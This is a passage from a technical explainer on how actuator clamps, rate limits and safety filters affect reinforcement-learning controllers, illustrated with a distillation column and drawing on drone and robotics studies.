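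Training can adjust ρ only when the clamp binds. When the controller stays within its limits, the requested and applied values are equal, and changing ρ has no effect. A training program that includes only small upsets will leave ρ at its starting value, even if that value is badly wrong.

Félix-Arredondo and colleagues also trained a back-calculation gain, in simulations that combined a PID controller with a small recurrent network. They started from a heavily tuned PID controller. Training typically changed the proportional and integral gains by less than 4 per cent, but changed the derivative filter and anti-windup settings by as much as 29 per cent. The combined controller lowered the tracking cost by 1.9 to 3.5 per cent, but the experiments don't show how much of that came from the anti-windup setting.

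### Memory in a neural policy

A policy that reads only the present tray temperature and steam flow cannot wind up, because it does not accumulate past error. When the tray becomes 1 °C too hot, the policy's output depends only on the current readings, regardless of what happened earlier.

The plant can still drift while the limit binds. If a clamp keeps the outflow of the small drum in the rate-limit example 0.5 t/h below its inflow for 30 minutes, the level rises by 15 percentage points. If the outflow can then exceed the inflow by only 0.5 t/h, the level needs another 30 minutes to recover. During the recovery the level is still too high, so the controller should keep the outflow at its limit, although this can look like windup on a trend chart. A wound-up controller would keep the outflow at its limit even after the level had crossed its target.

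The basic loop below a memoryless policy can also wind up. If low steam pressure keeps the flow below its setpoint, the flow controller's integral term may grow until the pressure recovers, unless the DCS prevents it.

RL policies tend to leave a small lasting error, so designers often give them some memory, for example by supplying the accumulated error as an input. On the column, that input would reach 60 °C-minutes during the cold spell and then take an hour to return to zero with the tray 1 °C too hot. The policy's behaviour during that hour would depend on what it had learned about such large values, which it may never have encountered in training.

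Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, kept the running total of errors bounded by multiplying it by 0.99 before adding each new error. Their controller ran 50 times a second, so old errors faded within seconds. At the column's one-minute interval, the same factor would barely help, because the total would still reach 52 after the 30-minute cold spell. A factor of 0.9 would hold it to 19.

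In real flights, the drone's policy left a steady error that did not appear consistently in simulation. Bøhn and colleagues tried making the accumulated error fade more slowly or not at all, but neither change removed the steady error. They did not measure windup, but they suggest that the network's output may have levelled off before the accumulated error could have its full effect.

Another option is to keep the integral term outside the network. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) describes a policy with two outputs for each actuator. One acts directly and the other feeds an integrator. Back-calculation reduces the integrator whenever the sum of the two exceeds the limit. In simulations of a power grid and an electric motor, this design cut steady-state error by up to 52 per cent compared with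 a standard policy, although training results varied more. The paper did not test the design without back-calculation, so its results don't show how much windup back-calculation prevented.

*Advanced control based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) similarly puts an integrator with anti-windup beside the network and accounts for the integrator's limits during training. Engineers can inspect and reset a separate integrator far more easily than a memory inside the network.

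A recurrent network carries an internal state from one interval to the next. In the common LSTM design, the output is bounded, but the memory cells behind it can keep accumulating. Suppose one cell rises to 6 during the cold spell and then falls by 0.1 a minute. The network passes the cell's value through the tanh function, which flattens out near 1. Over the next 40 minutes, the cell falls from 6 to 2, but tanh falls only from almost 1.00 to 0.96, so the policy's request would hardly change. A trained network may learn to clear its memory much sooner. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues call it an empirical question whether an LSTM's cells learn to integrate at all.

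In *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026), a PID controller spent 14.5 per cent of a run at the actuator limits, while a neural version with a tanh output never reached them. But if designers scale a policy's bounded output to 16.0 to 24.0 t/h and an operator clamps the steam at 21.0 t/h, the policy can still set a steam flow higher than the column receives.

Anti-windup corrections can in principle act on any controller's internal state. *Deep unfolding-based output feedback control design for linear systems with input saturation* (2020) adds such a correction to the state of a general linear controller. With an LSTM, nobody knows in advance which cells to correct or by how much. It seems more practical to give the network the applied value as an input during training and let it learn the correction.

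A network without internal memory can still have memory through its inputs. If the policy receives its previous request and has learned to add 0.1 t/h when the tray is 2 °C too cold, its requests will climb past the clamp just as the integral term did. Bøhn and colleagues' policy received its previous commands as inputs. Giving the policy the applied value instead prevents this windup.

### Learning from clamped actions

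A controller that keeps learning in operation can misestimate the effect of its actions when a clamp limits them. Suppose it requests an increase in steam flow from 20.0 to 23.0 t/h, but the clamp allows only 21.0, and the tray warms by 4 °C. If the learning program records this result against the requested flow, it will estimate that steam warms the tray by only 1.3 °C per t/h, when the true figure is 4 °C. If the engineers later widened the range, a controller that needed 4 °C of warming would add 3.0 t/h and heat the tray by 12 °C.

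Recording the applied value avoids this error when the program is learning how the plant responds. *Robust synchronization and policy adaptation for networked heterogeneous agents* (2024) uses a related method from adaptive control, which calculates the part of the tracking error that the limit caused and removes it before the controller adapts. The paper supports this method with a proof that the error stays bounded, but the proof doesn't show how badly a controller would do without the correction.

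In *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) report a related problem in training, which they call action windup. In the type of RL they used, the network outputs an average action, and the training program randomly samples actions around it to find better ones.

Suppose a program's steam requests average 20.9 t/h with a standard deviation of 0.25, and delivering the maximum of 21.0 earns a good reward. Requests for 21.2 and 21.6 both deliver 21.0 and earn the same reward, so training can push the average above the limit. Once the average reaches 22.0, fewer than one request in 30,000 falls below 21.0, so the column gets the same steam almost every time and the program has effectively stopped exploring.

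Williams and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. With the action limits scaled to −1 and 1, and μ for the average action, it is

c × mean of max( |μ| − 0.9, 0 )²

Averages between −0.9 and 0.9 incur no penalty. On the column, the penalty would begin at 20.9 t/h. The program doubles c when the averages stray too far and halves it when they stay well inside that range, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

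The penalty was tested on a simulated space shuttle that had to glide as far north as possible and finish at a set height, speed and angle. The two policies in the table differed only in the penalty. The return is the total reward. The last two rows cover 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Result | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude reached from the standard start | 29.96° | 24.72° |
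| Average return | 34.67 | 28.65 |
| Flights that missed the final conditions | 0 | 7 |

A conventional optimiser reached 32.19°. Williams and colleagues say that without the penalty, the average action drifted beyond its limit in several parts of the flight and never came back. They don't plot the drift. The comparison also appears to use one training run per version, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

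This kind of windup is in the network's weights, so it stays in the finished policy until somebody retrains it, whereas the integral term's windup wears off after 40 minutes.

Two apparent fixes have drawbacks, according to Williams and colleagues. Replacing each request with its clipped value in the learning calculation biases the result. Passing the action through tanh keeps it within bounds, but the value going into tanh can still grow without limit. (Some other ways of representing actions avoid the drift altogether.)

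*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports the tanh problem in a flight controller that learned as it flew. Aggressive exploration pushed the inputs to tanh so far from zero that its slope fell to 0.001 or less, and learning slowed because each update depends on that slope. A penalty on abrupt actions kept the inputs within 0.6 of zero, where the slope is at least 0.7.

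### Testing a policy for windup

The Sandia and flight-control experiments measured problems during learning, and Lawrence and colleagues showed how a tuned PID controller recovers from a limit. None of the studies of neural policies measured how long a policy took to recover after a clamp had been binding, so the delays from accumulated errors, recurrent memory and past requests are inferred from how such controllers work.

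Engineers could measure the delay in a simulator by clamping the column's steam at 21.0 t/h and applying the cold feed for 30 minutes. The delay is the time from when the tray crosses its target to when the policy's request drops below 21.0 t/h. They would repeat the test with a 60-minute cold spell. A memoryless policy should show the same delay both times if the tray recovers along the same path, while a delay that grows with the length of the cold spell suggests windup. Running the test again with the applied steam as an input instead of the policy's past requests would show whether those requests caused the windup.

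## When training and operation have different limits

Engineers may train the column's policy in a simulator without a move limit and then run it in a plant with a limit of 0.1 t/h per minute. Or they may train it with that limit and keep running it after they raise the limit. Either way, its requests no longer produce the same steam flows as in training, and the policy can't adapt because its training has finished.

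### Free in training, limited in the plant

A clamp added after training delays large corrections, with the phase lag already described for rate limits. The policy also hasn't learned to move early to make up for the clamp. Suppose a colder feed will arrive at a known time, the policy receives that time as an input, and the new feed needs 1.0 t/h more steam. Assume again that the tray responds at once. A policy trained without a move limit gains nothing by acting before the feed changes, because in training it can add the whole 1.0 t/h in that minute. With the clamp in place, the tray is 4 °C too cold when the feed changes and takes ten minutes to recover. A policy trained with the clamp could start five minutes early. The tray would get 2 °C too hot before the change and 2 °C too cold after it, which halves both the peak and the accumulated error.

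A clamp can't add the early move, since it only alters requests the policy has already made. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the same point about safety filters in *FAITH*. The usual filter picks the permitted action closest to the current request, regardless of the effect on later rewards. In one of their tests, a simulated car had to drive in circles without leaving a permitted zone. A policy that had trained through the filter achieved a return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for one that had not. Some of that gap may come from the filter, which was trained alongside each policy and was slightly less reliable in the second case. On a simpler task, moving a mass along a line, the policy that had not trained through the filter did only about 4 per cent worse.

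### A drone with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested the mismatch in both directions on a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. At each of 250 steps it earned up to one point for staying close to a moving target, so the maximum score was 250. The drone could not follow the whole path without breaking a limit, because the permitted region was 5 per cent smaller than the figure of eight.

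At each step, their filter uses a model of the drone to predict its motion 20 steps ahead and check whether the requested rotor thrusts leave a way to stay within the limits on position, speed and tilt. If they don't, it changes the thrusts only as much as needed to stay within those limits. It can therefore allow a large thrust in the middle of the permitted region but block a small one near the edge. The column's fixed clamp, in contrast, reduces 21.5 t/h to 21.0 whatever the tray temperature.

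Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested it from 100 starting points. Policies trained with the filter began every practice flight from a state the filter classified as safe, and they lost points based on the squared size of the filter's corrections. Some of the other policies lost a fixed number of points for each step outside the limits. The table gives the average and spread of the scores and a measure of how abruptly the rotor thrusts changed.

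| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Abruptness, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 |
| No filter, 0.1 per step outside limits | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 |
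| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 |

Adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowered the score from 222.1 to 200.2. This drop overstates the effect of the mismatch, because the unfiltered drone earned some of its points outside the permitted region. It is fairer to compare the filtered scores, which were 200.2 for this policy and 214.1 for the one trained with the filter, a difference of about 7 per cent. A policy trained without the filter, but with a small penalty for leaving the region, made up almost three quarters of that difference. The differences between the filtered scores are all smaller than the spread of those scores.

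Removing the filter hurt performance far more. With a correction penalty of 0.1, the score fell from 212.6 to 11.2. With a penalty of 10, the average score was the same with and without the filter, but the spread without it was 50 points, so some flights must still have gone badly. Every version broke limits without the filter.

In the real flights, the policy set target tilt angles for an inner PID loop, much as the column's policy sets flows for the loops below it. The drone flew its figure twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum score of 375, and each version made five flights, all with the filter on. The policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 263.5, and the best one trained with the filter scored 316.1, a gain of 20 per cent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger than in simulation because the real drone's filter was more cautious, so adding it changed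 the policy's environment more. But a policy trained without the filter and with a penalty of 1 for leaving the region scored 311.7, so most of the gain again didn't require training with the filter. The paper reports no real flights with the filter off, so the evidence that policies come to rely on the filter is only from simulation.

### Chattering

Chattering is rapid back-and-forth movement that can start when a policy keeps requesting something the filter forbids. The filter turns the drone back from the edge. It then allows the next request, which sends the drone outwards, and turns it back again. A fixed range clamp doesn't cause chattering when the request is steady, because it reduces 21.5 t/h to 21.0 every minute. An override that cuts the steam when the tray gets too hot and releases it when the tray cools could cause a similar cycle if the policy keeps requesting more steam.

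The abruptness measure in the table takes the change in the inputs u at each step, divides it by the step length δt, and combines all the steps:

abruptness = √( Σ ‖(u(k) − u(k−1)) / δt‖² )

The double bars combine changes in several inputs into the square root of the sum of their squares. On the column, steam that alternates by 0.1 t/h every minute for an hour scores 0.77, while a single justified move of 1.0 t/h scores 1.0. The measure therefore can't distinguish chattering from a few large moves, and a longer run scores higher. It works for the drone comparison because every version flew the same path for the same time.

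Training with a penalty seems to have reduced chattering more than training with the filter did. In simulation, the policies trained without a filter but with a penalty of 1 scored 3.2, close to the smoothest filter-trained policies. On the real drone they were the smoothest of all, scoring 143.8, compared with 154.0 for the best filter-trained policy and 237.3 for the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty.

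### Relying on the limit

A policy can depend on a clamp for stability as well as safety. Suppose the column's policy is trained with the 0.1 t/h move limit in place and learns to request 24.0 t/h of steam whenever the tray is too cold and 16.0 t/h whenever it is too hot. This crude rule works well with the move limit, which keeps the tray's swings to 0.4 °C, much as it kept the unstable predictive controller's swings small. Without the limit, the steam jumps between 16.0 and 24.0 t/h and the tray swings through 32 °C, far enough to cause a trip. Training did not penalize the extreme requests because the move limit kept them from reaching the simulated column.

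*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) and *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested policies with their filters switched off after training. Yang and colleagues simulated an agent steering around obstacles to a goal in 1,000 random layouts. Hamilton and colleagues simulated spacecraft docking and a pendulum that had to stay upright, with a backup controller that took over when the policy's request would lead to an unsafe state. A penalty in the table means that the policy also lost reward when the filter stepped in.

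| Task | Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Obstacles | Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter only | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter only | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |
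| Pendulum | Either | 100% | 100% |

On the obstacle task, a policy trained with neither filter nor penalty succeeded 51.4 per cent of the time. The policy trained with a filter did worse than this once the filter was removed, so it had learned behaviour that was harmful without the filter. Training with the penalty alone gave a success rate of 91.9 per cent, almost as high as training with both.

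Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and concluded that agents "sometimes" come to rely on the filter. Within a single row of the table, some of the ten random seeds produced policies that needed the filter and others didn't. An average over seeds is therefore weak evidence about the one policy a plant installs. That policy needs its own simulator test with the limits loosened, even if earlier versions from the same training program passed.

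*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a safety filter, without any knowledge of it, can perform as well as the best safe policy. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires the filter to keep the system in states from which it can remain safe, and to pass unchanged every request that would already do this. A fixed clamp doesn't meet the second requirement. When the column's tray is on target, adding 0.5 t/h of steam warms it by 2 °C, well inside the alarm limit, but the clamp still cuts the move to 0.1 t/h. The proof also covers a policy that keeps its filter, so engineers who plan to remove the filter can't rely on the proof.

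### Clipping several variables separately

When a policy changes two manipulated variables at once, clamping each separately can change the direction of the combined move. Suppose the policy requests 0.4 t/h more steam and 0.8 t/h more reflux, perhaps to purify both products, and each has a move limit of 0.1 t/h. Each t/h of steam warms the tray by 4 °C, and each t/h of reflux cools it by 3 °C. The requested move would cool the tray by 0.8 °C, but clipping both changes to 0.1 t/h would warm it by 0.1 °C. Dividing both changes by eight instead would fit the limits and keep their ratio, so the tray would cool by 0.1 °C.

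| Move | Steam, t/h | Reflux, t/h | Eventual effect on the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | +0.40 | +0.80 | −0.8 °C |
| Clipped separately | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.1 °C |
| Scaled together | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.1 °C |

The policy's requested moves would cool the tray, but clipping them separately warms it at first. If the policy keeps outputting the same final setpoints, steam reaches its setpoint after four minutes and reflux after eight. The moves made by minute four would warm the tray by 0.4 °C, and only the remaining reflux moves cool it. With scaling, both MVs reach their setpoints at minute eight and the tray cools throughout, so keeping the direction of the requested moves takes no longer than clipping them separately.

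Scaling works less well than clipping when both moves change the tray temperature in the same direction. If the tray is too hot and the policy requests 0.4 t/h less steam and 0.8 t/h more reflux, the first minute's clipped moves cool the tray by 0.7 °C, while the scaled moves cool it by 0.5 °C. If the reflux is already at the top of its range, its permitted increase is zero, so scaling reduces the steam cut to zero as well. A plant that scales its moves needs an exception for that case.

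Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, found that scaling whole commands to fit the limit worked worse than clipping each axis separately on a simulated robot arm. They merged consecutive commands in recordings of people operating the arm, which doubled the speed, and trained a policy on the result. The controller can move the arm at most 5 cm along each axis in one interval, and 60 per cent of the merged commands exceeded this. Success at placing a can in the right compartment fell from 92 to 60 per cent with clipping. Scaling kept each command's direction but gave only 48 per cent, because the arm then moved even less of the commanded distance. At triple speed, 72 per cent of the commands exceeded the limit and success was 1 per cent.

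Clipping each move separately also turns different requests into the same move. Requests for 0.4 steam with 0.8 reflux and 0.8 steam with 0.4 reflux both become 0.1 steam with 0.1 reflux. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) describes this in learned driving, where limits on acceleration and steering rate reduce many commands to the same one at the edge of the allowed range. The policy's own action then doesn't show what the car will do.

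### Slowing down along the intended path

Li and colleagues also measured how far a robot could stray before it failed. They randomly sped up or slowed down one short stretch of each run. The success rate stayed near normal until the arm was 40 to 90 mm off its usual path, depending on the task. Beyond that, it dropped to between 15 and 40 per cent and changed little as the arm strayed further. A limit may therefore seem harmless until a slightly larger distortion takes the policy into conditions absent from its training.

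Path-consistent filtering tries to prevent this by changing the speed of the planned motion but not its path. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), the filter turns the policy's next several actions into one smooth trajectory. Before each small step, it checks that the robot could still stop safely on the same path. If a person might get in the way, the robot brakes and continues once the path is clear.

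In a test, a real robot put red blocks in a box while a person took away the green ones. It succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 runs with the braking filter, and in 43 per cent with a reactive filter that pushed the arm away from the person. With no filter, it completed the task in 77 per cent of runs but broke the safety limits in every one. Römer and colleagues had prepared the policy for braking by leaving speed out of its inputs, so those inputs were much the same whether the arm was moving or had stopped halfway along the path.

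Slowing a robot down can make it fail more often. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSpeed*, took trained policies for four tasks on a real robot and split each planned movement into smaller ones. Average success fell from 93.8 per cent to 82.5 at a requested half speed, 66.2 at three tenths and 55.0 at one fifth. Success seems to depend more on where in the task the robot slows than on its average speed. The paper's own method slows the robot less when its planned movements change direction, as they often do during grasping and placing. It kept success at 93.8 per cent at an actual speed of 0.47 times the original, while plain slowing had already reduced success to 82.5 per cent at 0.57 times.

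Scaling the steam and reflux moves together is the column's nearest equivalent to keeping to the path. This suits planned changes, such as a switch to a different product specification, where the controller can take 20 minutes instead of 10. It suits disturbances much less, because a warming feed keeps heating the tray while the controller slows down, whereas a robot can stop and wait for a hand to move away. A column policy's inputs also often include several past temperatures, which show how fast the tray is changing, so a slowed transition may differ from those in its training.

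### Few tests in process control

Very few published process-control experiments seem to train a policy without a clamp, add one afterwards and measure the loss of performance. Most of the evidence comes from robots, drones and simulated vehicles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a primer, discusses input limits as part of the training set-up and advises that tight limits generally make a policy learn faster. That gives developers a reason to train in a narrow range, but a policy trained between 19.0 and 21.0 t/h has had no training on how the column behaves at 23.0 t/h.

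The sizes of the effects measured on robots probably don't carry over to plants. A drone that gets the wrong thrust can crash within a second, while a column that gets slightly the wrong amount of steam usually settles at the wrong temperature. Most of the experiments also used filters that respond to the predicted state, whereas a fixed clamp distorts requests more simply and predictably. The causes of the losses are more general. A policy trained without a limit hasn't learned to allow for it, and training with the limit always in place may never have penalized extreme requests.

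The missing experiment would take few resources. A team could train one policy with a clamp and one without on a simulated plant such as the Tennessee Eastman process, and run each with the clamp on and off over several random seeds. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' comparison covers the same four combinations and could serve as a template.

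## Training a controller with its deployment limits in place

Engineers can train a policy with a clamp in place if it will run with one. They then have to choose the policy's inputs, how the limit acts on its output, and which version of each action the learning program stores. They also need a plan for changing the limits, because a policy fitted closely to a move limit of 0.1 t/h may behave badly under a limit of 0.5 t/h.

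### Where to put the clamp

The simulator's clamp should match the plant's in detail, including the units of the rate limit and the order in which it applies the range and rate limits. If the plant has two rate clamps in a row, the simulator should have both.

Engineers can make the clamp part of the simulated plant. The learning program sends a request, gets back a temperature and a reward, and learns the clamp's effect from experience. Alternatively, they can make the clamp the last step of the policy's own calculation, so the program can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change the applied steam. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that under mild assumptions the best achievable result is the same either way, but the choice affects how easily training reaches that result. Putting the clamp in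 the simulated plant leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, while building it into the policy adds computation to training.

### The last applied value as an input

Under a move limit, the same temperature and the same request can have different results. If the tray is 2 °C too cold and the policy requests 21.0 t/h of steam, a move limit of 0.1 t/h gives the column 20.1 t/h when the current flow is 20.0, but 21.0 t/h when it is 20.9. The 0.9 t/h difference eventually makes the tray 3.6 °C hotter in the second case. A policy that receives only the temperature can't distinguish the two cases, and the learning program treats the difference as noise.

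Most RL algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the current inputs contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, prove that adding the previous action to the inputs restores this property under a rate limit. In their setting, every action takes effect as the policy outputs it. On a plant with further clamps downstream, the previous-action input has to be the value applied after clamping.

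Other limiters with a memory need the same treatment. If the supervisory clamp measures moves from its own last output while the DCS ramps separately, the policy needs both values. A smoothing filter has an internal state too, and *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* notes that a single network may need that state as an input. (Its own controller avoids this by splitting the job between an outer and an inner network, with the filter between them.)

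### What clipping does to the learning signal

Many RL programs train a second network, called the critic, to predict the total future reward of an action. They then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the critic's prediction. They find that direction from the slope, which is how much the prediction changes when the requested action changes slightly.

Beyond a clamp, the true slope is zero, because different requests deliver the same steam and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the clamp is the policy's last step, a request beyond the limit gives the program no information about which way to adjust the steam, though it can still learn about the reflux if that move is within its own limit. If the clamp is in the simulator, the critic only approximates the flat region, so some slope remains, but it may point the wrong way. In Markgraf and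 colleagues' experiments, aliasing did more harm when the limit was inside the policy, but with suitable remedies that arrangement could match or beat putting the limit in the simulator.

When each variable has its own limits, clipping gives the closest permitted action. Projection extends this to limits that tie variables together. For example, if two columns share a boiler that can supply 41 t/h, and the policy requests 21.0 t/h for one and 22.0 for the other, the closest permitted pair is 20.0 and 21.0. Finding the closest permitted action generally requires solving a small optimisation problem. Aliasing still occurs, because requests for 22.0 and 23.0 lead to the same pair.

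The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the gap between the requested and applied values, like the correction penalty in the drone study. A request for 20.5 that delivers 20.1 is then penalised more than a request for 20.2 that delivers the same steam, so training moves requests back towards the limit. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than fixed penalties or none. The flight-control paper instead penalises the policy's moves directly and adjusts the penalty's weight according to how the moves compare with the actuator's rate limit, which reduces manual tuning.

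### Storing the requested or the applied action

The critic should train on the same kind of action that it will later score. In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) compared 13 algorithms on simulated robots, with ten training runs for each combination of algorithm and limit. One common method stored the applied action but used the critic to score the policy's raw requests. The critic had no data on requests beyond the limits, so its scores for them were unreliable.

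On a cold column, for example, all the stored moves would lie between −0.1 and +0.1 t/h, and the larger increases would have earned more reward. The critic might then predict that a move of +2.0 would be even better. If the program stores the requested moves instead, the critic can learn that a request for +2.0 does no better than one for +0.1.

The table gives average rewards for versions of one algorithm, TD3. The penalty applies to requests beyond the limits.

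| Task and limit | Applied action stored | Requested action stored | Requested action stored, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, tight torque limit | −4.65 | 17.81 | 19.70 |
| Robot arm, loose power limit | 17.59 | 17.32 | 17.15 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot), power limit | 6,062 | 8,255 | 8,475 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), combined limits | 987 | 3,179 | 3,261 |

The choice made hardly any difference under the loose limit, which probably bound less often. Storing the applied action also works if the program passes each request through the limit before the critic scores it. On the arm with the tight torque limit, Kasaura and colleagues got an average of 19.12 this way, but the method took far more computing time.

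Some algorithms need the requested action for another reason. The widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares how likely the old and new versions of a policy are to make the same request. In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues make this comparison with the requested actions but use the rewards earned by the filtered ones. A program that learns a model of the plant needs the applied action, so recording both is safest.

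### DD-SRad's squashing formula

Smooth squashing avoids the flat region by bending every output into the permitted interval. Liao and colleagues' method, DD-SRad, does this separately for each variable. In the column's notation, with u for the network's raw output, the largest permitted move is

R = min(Δ, H − a(k−1)) if u is positive

R = min(Δ, a(k−1) − L) if u is negative

and the new steam setpoint is

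a(k) = a(k−1) + R × u / √(1 + u²)

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the result stays within both the move limit and the range. With the steam at 20.0 t/h and u at 1, the setpoint rises by 0.071 to 20.071 t/h. At 20.95 t/h, the upper limit is only 0.05 t/h away, so the same output adds 0.035 t/h. The result can approach a limit but not reach it.

The next table gives each slope as a fraction of the slope at u = 0. The values in the clipping column hold if an output of 1 corresponds to the full move.

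| Output u | DD-SRad move, t/h | Slope, clipping | Slope, tanh | Slope, DD-SRad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0075 |

DD-SRad's slope also shrinks, though much more slowly than tanh's. Liao and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on u² to keep the outputs where the slope is useful.

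Because each variable has its own R, a tight limit on one doesn't restrict the others. Some earlier methods confined the combined move to a circle whose radius had to equal the smallest limit. With limits of 0.1 t/h on steam and 0.5 on reflux, the rectangle of permitted moves has 6.4 times the area of that circle.

Liao and colleagues compared DD-SRad with two kinds of clipping on simulated robots whose joints had different rate limits. The critic's training took the clipping into account in only one of the two. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five training runs with the SAC algorithm.

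| Robot | Clipping left out of the critic's training | Clipping included | DD-SRad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1,517 ± 137 | 1,998 ± 125 | 3,112 ± 788 |
| Humanoid | 5,191 ± 346 | 5,204 ± 176 | 5,620 ± 215 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,798 ± 246 | 3,796 ± 59 | 4,290 ± 682 |
| Hopper | 1,278 ± 165 | 2,319 ± 208 | 2,610 ± 183 |

DD-SRad at least doubled the score of the first method on three of the four robots, but on HalfCheetah and Hopper more than three quarters of that gain came from including the clipping in the critic's training. The further gain from smooth squashing is less certain. On HalfCheetah it was 494 points, smaller than the 682-point spread in DD-SRad's scores. With TD3, DD-SRad again had the highest average on all four robots, with a clear lead on Ant (4,260 ± 176, against 2,917 ± 289 for the method that included clipping in the critic's training).

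With a spread like the one on Ant under SAC, engineers would want to train several policies and test each before choosing.

### When rate limits slow learning

Merton, Delamore and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following*, trained a policy to steer a simulated student racing car between cones at a constant 4 metres per second. They counted the practice runs it needed before it could complete five laps in a row. The policy needed 351 runs with no limit on how fast the steering could turn, 624 with a limit of 180 degrees per second, 615 with 135 and 735 with 112.5. With a limit of 90, it never completed five laps in a row. A second method, which learned from an expert's driving, needed 121 runs without a limit and 1,386 with the 112.5 limit.

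The car could physically do almost as much with a steering rate limit of 90 as with one of 112.5. Swinging the steering across its full range takes 0.40 seconds instead of 0.32, and the car travels about 30 cm in the extra time. The sudden failure therefore looks more like a learning problem than a driving one. The policy's inputs were the positions of six nearby cones and didn't include the current steering angle. Merton and colleagues blame this omission for the failure of a reward meant to make the steering smoother, and it may also have hampered learning under the rate limit. The numbers are also rough, since each appears to come from one run, and the paper's text implies 488 practice runs without a rate limit while its table gives 351.

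Rate limits can also prevent a learning program from exploring. Suppose it tries a new random steam request between 16.0 and 24.0 t/h every minute. Under a 0.1 t/h move limit, most of the upward and downward moves cancel out, so the applied steam stays around 20.0 t/h with a standard deviation of only 0.45 and almost never passes 22.0. Holding each random request for an hour would move the column over a much wider range.

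The permitted moves may also be too small for the task. When Liao and colleagues used SAC to train a controller for the HalfCheetah running task, it scored about 40 per cent lower with tight limits than with wide ones, because running requires large joint movements.

Some restrictions speed up learning. In one driving task in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a policy trained with a safety filter learned substantially faster than one trained without it, probably because the filter prevented attempts that would have ended with the car hitting a wall. A narrow range can likewise keep the program from searching useless regions. A rate limit, however, mainly lengthens the time between a decision and its full effect, which makes it harder for the program to tell which decision earned the reward.

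### Fixed setpoints and masks

Another option is to give the policy a short list of permitted actions. In the heating network described in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, the policy can switch each of three heat producers off or run it at one of two fixed setpoints. It can also charge the heat store, discharge it or leave it idle, for a total of 81 combinations. The developers also used a mask, which removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. The mask keeps the combined heat and power units running for at least three hours, or 60 control intervals, after each start. The policy's inputs include how long each unit has been running.

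On the column, the list of allowed moves could be −0.1, 0 and +0.1 t/h, with a mask that removes +0.1 when the steam flow reaches 21.0 t/h. No request would exceed a limit, so there would be no aliasing. But the smallest correction would change the tray temperature by 0.4 °C, and the policy could never settle on a steam flow between two steps.

The heating policy ran stably, as the restrictions intended. In simulation, it cut operating costs to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, from 8.8 under the conventional rules. On the real system, it cost slightly more than those rules, at 8.6 cents against 8.3. The paper says that fixed setpoints limit what a policy can gain, but it attributes the policy's failure to exploit changing energy prices mainly to missing forecasts and to how the reward weighted future costs. The result therefore isn't strong evidence against short lists of actions.

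### What the filtering theorem covers

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac) gives a theoretical reason to train with the limits in place. Its theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that keeps the system in states from which it can stay safe and passes every safe request unchanged.

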